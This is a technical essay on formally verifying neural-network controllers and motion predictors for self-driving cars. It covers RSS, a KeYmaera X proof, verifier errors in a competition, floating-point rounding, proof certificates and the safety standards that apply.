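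Defenders of RSS usually answer the charge of over-caution by saying that it does not assume the physical worst case. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that human drivers do not expect the car in front to brake like a race car, so a self-driving car should not have to either. The parameters of RSS describe reasonably foreseeable behaviour, and developers can adjust them to local expectations. This makes RSS practical, but it requires someone to decide which collisions the proof will leave out. Lowering B from 8 to 6 m/s² shrinks the gap in the example from 28 to 23 metres, but the proof then no longer covers a driver who brakes at 7 m/s².

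RSS also rests on an idea of shared responsibility. *Vision Zero* (2019) argues that accidents caused by bad decisions could disappear if everyone complied with the rules. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) considers it unrealistic to expect every driver to follow them exactly at all times, but finds RSS useful for deciding who was responsible for an accident. Because other drivers may break the rules, a proof that the self-driving car will not be to blame for an accident does not guarantee that its passenger will not be hurt.

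### The KeYmaera X proof

The 2025 proof by Prebet and colleagues shows how far this approach can go when every assumption is explicit. It uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. When the self-driving car is the one behind, the theorem assumes that:

- both cars drive in one straight lane, never reverse, and never exceed a top speed;
- the other car may choose any acceleration at any time, but never brakes harder than B;
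- the self-driving car can always brake at b or harder, and checks the situation at least every T seconds;
- at the start, the self-driving car could still stop behind the other car if both braked.

The last condition is

xₑ + vₑ²/(2b) + L < x_o + v_o²/(2B),

where xₑ and vₑ are the position and speed of the self-driving car, x_o and v_o are those of the other car, and L is the length of a car. Prebet and colleagues prove that the cars then never collide, however long the journey lasts. The proof is an induction: if the condition holds at one moment, every action that the rules allow preserves it. The computer took about 15 seconds to check the main proof.

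The rules allow any acceleration that leaves room to brake after another T seconds. Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s, with b = 4, B = 8 and T = 0.5. Braking immediately requires a gap of 14.1 metres. Holding speed until the next check adds 7.5 metres, so it requires a gap of 21.6 metres.

This gives a simple runtime monitor for the controller's decisions. If the gap is 18 metres and the neural controller outputs a command to hold speed, the monitor makes the car brake instead. A shield picks the network's highest-ranked action among those the rules allow. Both work without access to the network's weights.

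#### Two networks, tested and verified

The rules can also be verified as a property of the network itself, as Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer showed in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. The verifier must prove that the network chooses an allowed action in every state satisfying the braking condition. The existing theorem then implies collision freedom for unlimited time. Because the condition contains squared speeds, which standard verifiers cannot handle, Teuber and colleagues built a method that splits such properties into simpler ones.

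Prebet and colleagues applied this to two networks that choose between braking, coasting and accelerating. They trained the first in a widely used highway simulator, where the car ahead rarely brakes hard. For the second, they added frequent emergency braking to the training and used only two layers of 16 neurons.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 tests with the car ahead braking hard | 996 | 0 |
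| Sets of counterexamples found by the verifier | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to find them | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes when simulated from the counterexamples, with the car ahead braking hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The second network passed all 1,000 tests but could still crash in thousands of ways. A few of the simulated crashes occurred only because the simulator moved the cars in steps that were too coarse, but nearly all remained with finer steps.

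With a monitor or a shield, the first network had no crashes in 1,000 tests in which the car ahead braked hard. Its average driving score, which takes crashes into account, rose from 5.4 to 16.5. So a network that fails verification badly can still be safe to use inside a checked layer, at least in this setting.

That setting is narrow, with no lane changes, bends, junctions or pedestrians. Prebet and colleagues needed extra assumptions to account for cars further ahead when they verified the second network. The theorem also does not cover braking as it works in the simulator's default configuration, where the brake command only lowers a target speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to that command by speeding up to 15 m/s.

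### Does real traffic stay within the limits?

Recorded traffic usually stays well within physical limits. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) analysed almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen to find values for the limits that developers are expected to state under the IEEE 2846-2022 standard. The recordings covered 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the one in front never braked harder than 2.01 m/s². In 132 cases involving cyclists, the hardest braking was 2.46 m/s².

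Using 2 m/s² as the limit would be dangerous. The RSS formula required no gap with B = 2, but 28 metres with B = 8. These recordings contain no emergency stops, but people sometimes have to make them. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, the next comparable case has about a 1 in 329 chance of exceeding the largest of 328 values. A car that is driven a lot would meet a case that exceeds it quite often.

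Drivers break traffic rules much more often than they reach physical limits. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) scored how well drivers in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset kept a safe distance, using 14.3 million data points. The overall score was 0.867, where 1 means strict compliance. Almost 80% of the scores were 0.75 or higher, so strong violations were fairly rare but small ones were common. Some of the worst scores came from detection errors that made vehicles appear to overlap. On highways, *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) found many speeding and following-distance violations, and fewer violations involving overtaking or lane changes.

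A set that excludes speeding or tailgating will therefore often be wrong. The software can stop relying on a rule once it sees a driver break it, but that first violation still falls outside the set. A bound with a margin, such as a top speed well above the legal limit, is safer but may still leave out a few cases. In the highway study, 99.92% of lane changes took less than 6 seconds, so a 6-second limit would be wrong for 8 lane changes in 10,000.

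Attaching a probability to the limits does not fully solve this. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) tested common statistical models of driver behaviour on highD, a set of drone recordings from German highways. None of the main types described human driving accurately at the failure rates safety requires, which the paper puts at one in 100 million or less. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) compared four kinds of probabilistic reachable set on the same recordings. All four predicted positions well 0.4 seconds ahead, but they differed clearly at longer horizons, especially when cars changed lanes.

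### Faster and learned reachable sets

Reachable sets can be slow to compute and too large, so recent work tries to compute them faster or learn smaller ones. The guarantee still holds if a sound method checks the result, but not if the learned set replaces the worst-case set.

In *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, Das and Ornik (2026) save time by computing only how far another vehicle can move in one direction, such as towards the self-driving car. In their example, a small vehicle's response to steering and acceleration is only roughly known. A full calculation covers every possible version of the vehicle and takes 0.46 seconds. Their method uses one version that should reach especially far in the chosen direction, and takes 0.15 seconds.

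In the five reported directions, the result fell short of the full set by up to 4.8%, or about 9 centimetres. The full set is an overestimate, so the true error may be smaller. But the method is not guaranteed to pick the version that reaches farthest, so its set is not a proven bound. Adding a 6% margin would cover these five directions but would not prove anything about other speeds or vehicles. The method is also slower than the full calculation if the car needs more than two directions.

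*Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces the calculation of reachable sets with a neural network trained on sets from a conventional program. The network takes in the current ranges of a vehicle's position, speed and controls, and outputs the ranges for the next step. Fan and colleagues report a large gain in speed without a substantial loss of accuracy. However, the output ranges are not guaranteed to contain every possible movement. Proving that they do would require verifying a network of eight transformer-style blocks with attention, which is the kind of problem that reachable sets were supposed to avoid.

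A learned set can also adapt to individual drivers. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the self-driving car keeps an ellipse that contains some initial guesses and every acceleration it has seen from another driver. It computes the reachable set from this ellipse, and enlarges the ellipse whenever the driver's acceleration falls outside it. The ellipse stays smaller around a calm driver, so the car can drive less defensively.

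The method can fail when a calm driver brakes hard for the first time, because the ellipse grows only after the car has observed the braking, and by then the car may be too close. Yang and colleagues note that their method is compatible with worst-case analysis if the initial guesses include the worst-case accelerations. But the ellipse never shrinks, so it would then be as large as the worst case from the start, and the car would gain nothing from learning. An engineer therefore has to choose between a smaller ellipse and the worst-case guarantee.

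Other methods are designed from the start to give a statistical guarantee. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) estimates reachable sets from sampled movements, and describes earlier work that checks learned sets with conformal prediction. *Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving* (2024) trains a network to output the area a vehicle may occupy, and evaluates the network by how small that area is and how often it contains the true path. Such sets can be much smaller than 67 metres of road, but they are valid only for traffic that resembles the recordings.

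## Checking a verification result before relying on it

When a supplier gives an assessor a motion predictor and a verifier's result that a property "holds", the result may be wrong because of a bug in the verifier, a mistake in the file that states the property, or rounding in the car's computer. The result may also be correct but apply to a different network or set of inputs from the ones the car will use.

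### Wrong answers from verifiers

In the regular track of the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues marked 1,135 answers from eight of the 13 tools as incorrect.

| Tool | Answers marked incorrect | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on text classifiers, the rest spread widely |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on text classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on text classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
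| SuperSimple | 14 | All on networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted handwritten digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | A network that encodes a 3-SAT puzzle |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The error count includes answers of "fails" with a missing or invalid counterexample, and many of the errors are probably of this kind rather than false proofs. Such errors are much less dangerous, because nobody would deploy a predictor on the basis of a "fails" answer. Agate, an early version of a new tool, never received credit for a counterexample, so most of its errors may be of this kind.

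NeuralSAT's eight errors on SoundnessBench are harder to dismiss. Each involves a property that α,β-CROWN disproved with a valid counterexample, so NeuralSAT gave either a false "holds" or a bad counterexample, but the published table does not show which. α,β-CROWN's own error was almost certainly a bad counterexample. No tool settled that property, so a false "holds" would have gone unnoticed.

The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They accept "holds" unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so they can miss false proofs. Two benchmarks reduce this problem. The designer of the 3-SAT networks knew beforehand that 50 of the puzzles had a solution and 50 did not. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and Vibecheck found 39, while PyRAT found only seven but gave no wrong answers. α,β-CROWN had an advantage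 because its own team designed SoundnessBench.

An assessor can run a similar test on the predictor itself. If its predicted path for a recorded scene strays 1.3 metres from the middle of the lane, the verifier should fail to prove a limit of 1.2 metres for any input set that contains the scene. Another quick test, built into ACT, runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with the verifier's bounds. A value clearly outside its bounds reveals a bug, but there may still be a bug even if the test passes.

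### Mistakes in the property file

The competition's property files describe a violation of the property, just as an SMT query does. For the three-neuron toy predictor and its limit of 1.2 metres, the file must therefore specify y > 1.2. If an engineer writes y ≤ 1.2 by mistake, a predictor that always strays by 5 metres would pass, because none of its outputs meet that condition.

An empty input set is harder to notice. Suppose one line of the file requires a speed of at least 5, in metres per second, and another requires a speed of at most 1, on the network's input scale of 0 to 1. No input meets both conditions, so every property holds for every network. The assessor can detect this by running the verifier on an absurd property for the same inputs, such as that every predicted path strays by more than a kilometre. If the verifier proves this property too, the input set is empty.

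Verifiers can also read the same file differently. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 1.0 of the competition's property language, VNN-LIB, had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed subtly. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for use in several programming languages. But a grammar cannot detect a well-formed statement of the wrong property, such as the formula in the GRIT paper that had its two goals swapped.

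### Rounding in the car's computer

Most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the car's computer rounds after nearly every operation. A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits, so the next one after 16,777,216 (2²⁴) is 16,777,218. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give this example:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0 in single precision, and 1 in double precision.

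The order of operations also matters. Subtracting first, as in 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, gives 1 even in single precision. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once.

Map coordinates can cause the same problem in a car. Western Germany is about 5.6 million metres north of the equator, and single-precision numbers that large are half a metre apart. If the self-driving car is at 5,626,000.2 metres and another car is at 5,626,008.3, the computer stores 5,626,000.0 and 5,626,008.5 and calculates a distance of 8.5 metres instead of 8.1. A proof that allows for 10 centimetres of error in the track does not cover this 40-centimetre error. The usual remedy is to subtract in double precision before passing the result to the network.

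Szász and colleagues built networks to expose differences between what a verifier proves and what the deployed program does, and tested eight well-known verifiers on them. None of the verifiers was sound for every way of running the networks. One network classified 98.11% of images correctly in one numerical precision and 0.11% in the other. An ordinary predictor is very unlikely to change this much, because these networks were designed to do so, but an assessor who does not trust the supplier has to consider that a predictor may have been designed the same way.

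Floating-point error can also make a verification result wrong for a network that wasn't built to exploit it, if the proof holds by only a small margin. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs to an already trained network that contradicted a complete verifier's claims of robustness.

A safety margin helps if it is large enough. Suppose a neuron adds up 80 products, none larger than 10 in size. In whatever order the computer adds them, standard error analysis limits the rounding error to

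n·u·S,

where n is the number of products, S is the sum of their sizes, and u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. Here that gives 80 × 2⁻²⁴ × 800, or about 0.004. If the computer does the whole sum in half precision to save time, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the limit becomes 31. Real errors are usually far smaller than these limits, but a proof has to allow for the worst case at every neuron, including the effect on later layers.

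Szász and colleagues note that bounds can be made sound if the car always performs the operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. The assessor should therefore ask whether the car's software keeps the order fixed.

#### The competition's new rule on tolerances

Rounding also makes it difficult to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to fall outside the stated limits by a small tolerance. For a property about speeds from 0 to 1, an input of 1.00001 might have counted, so one tool could correctly prove the property while another received credit for disproving it.

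Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the limits exactly, and its output has to break the property exactly when the organisers run the network with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, they do not penalise the tool that submitted it, but they do not use the counterexample against tools that answered "holds". For example, an output of 1.19995 metres would fall into this category if breaking the property required 1.2 metres. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the standard program also rounds and a borderline case could come out differently on another computer.

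### Proofs that a second program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A result that the property holds is harder to check, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying a mature verifier directly as close to infeasible. Some verifiers instead produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) explains the method for ReLU networks. The certificate lists the cases into which the verifier split the problem. For each case, it gives multipliers that combine the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict one another.

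The three-neuron toy predictor can serve as an example. When its two relevant neurons are both on, the proof needs four facts:

y = z₁ + z₂,  z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1,  z₂ = x₁ − x₂,  x₁ ≤ 1.

The multipliers are 1, 1, 1 and 2. Multiplying each fact by its multiplier and adding the results gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1.2. The other two cases have their own multipliers. The checker repeats these sums and confirms that the cases cover every possibility, and neither step depends on how the verifier found the multipliers. If a bug had led the verifier to "prove" a limit of 0.9, the checker would reject the certificate, because the input x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives an output of 1 and so no multipliers would work.

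The checker must also be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the checker built into Marabou uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) avoids this by writing the multipliers as fractions and checking them exactly. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes the first checker for neural network proofs that has been proved correct.

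#### What certificates cost

Verifiers record many intermediate results in case the proof needs them, which makes certificates extremely large. Isac and colleagues remove the unnecessary ones. On average, their best method made certificates 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, depending on the benchmark, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes another drawback of certificates. To produce one, a verifier has to switch off some of the techniques that make it fast, because certificates do not support them. It may therefore time out on a property that it could otherwise prove in time.

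Only a few verifiers produce certificates, usually in their own formats. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of Marabou that writes certificates in a standard format, so that an independent program can check them. This version produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases and clearly outperformed earlier tools that produce comparable proofs. The competition does not yet require certificates for "holds" results, though Ladner and colleagues list requiring them as a longer-term goal.

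This method works only for piecewise-linear networks, so it does not cover the attention layers in modern motion predictors. Even for a ReLU network, a certificate applies only to the network and property in the files, and usually only under real-number arithmetic. Checking it cannot show whether the engineer wrote the wrong property or the car runs a different network.

### A different network in the car

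Researchers often simplify a network to make it verifiable. One competition benchmark is based on YOLOv2, an object detector, but its designers replaced the main part with a much smaller network. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties for this simplified version, and those proofs don't apply to the original YOLOv2. In another benchmark, the designers combined several networks from a database program into one larger network, because verifiers could not easily handle the step that chooses between them. The designers of both benchmarks disclose these changes, but a supplier might report only that the predictor was "verified".

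Compressing a network before deployment causes a similar mismatch. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1, and engineers round each to one of 256 evenly spaced values so that it fits in eight bits. Each weight can change by up to 0.004. The weighted sum in a neuron with 80 inputs, each up to 10 in size, can then change by up to 80 × 10 × 0.004 = 3.2. A property proved for the original network might still hold for the compressed one, but it needs a new proof. Verifying the compressed network from the start may even be easier to do rigorously, because fixed-point arithmetic allows firm limits on rounding errors, as Szász and colleagues note.

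A retrained network needs a new proof. To check that the car uses the verified network, the assessor can compare a digital fingerprint of the verified file with that of the file in the car. If the files are in different formats, running both networks on the same recorded scenes may reveal a difference, but agreement on those scenes does not prove that the networks always agree.

#### Sensor errors outside the input set

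Even if a proof covers the right network, its input set may be too small. Suppose the proof allows each coordinate of a track to be off by up to 10 centimetres, and the real errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 centimetres. Each coordinate then stays within the limit 98.8% of the time. But if the errors are independent, at least one of a track's 16 coordinates exceeds the limit in 18% of cases. For the 80 coordinates of a pedestrian and four neighbours, the figure is 63%.

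Real errors also tend to persist from one moment to the next, and a passing lorry can hide a car so that several positions are missing from its track. The assessor can compare recorded sensor readings with more accurate measurements and count how many tracks fall inside the verified set. If few do, the proof rarely applies, even if it is correct.

### What standards ask for

Few standards deal with machine learning in safety-critical systems. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, names ISO/PAS 8800 for the automotive industry, ISO/IEC 24029 and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469, and says that they recommend formal verification for high-risk systems. This gives no reason to think that any of the three requires a formal proof of a motion predictor. The paper does not settle whether UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, or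 the UN regulations on automated driving require one. The assessor needs to check the current text of whichever rules apply where the car will drive.

According to Fink and colleagues, the three documents also recommend deriving the property in three steps. A safety engineer sets a general requirement based on the risks, a control engineer makes it concrete, and a formal methods specialist translates it into a form that a verifier can use. For the car edging out of a driveway, the general requirement might be that the predictor never rules out a stop, and the concrete version could be the minimum probability of 0.1 proposed earlier. These specialists often misunderstand each other, so the assessor should ask for all three versions and compare them.

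A proof is usually only part of a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) argue that evidence such as local robustness cannot justify a claim about the safety of the whole system. They start from such evidence and add evidence from the system's record in use.

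If the target is at most one dangerous failure in 10,000 encounters, an engineer with no earlier evidence needs about 30,000 failure-free encounters in a row to be 95% confident of meeting it. If proofs and other checks already justify 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000, about 8,300 failure-free encounters are enough, even under the least favourable assumptions about the remaining 10%. Justifying the 90% is difficult because no theorem converts a proof about small regions around recorded tracks into a failure rate on the road.

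This calculation assumes that encounters are independent and that neither the system nor its surroundings change. Zhao and colleagues note that an update or a move to a new environment can break the second assumption. A supplier who retrains the predictor every month may therefore never collect enough encounters with any one version.
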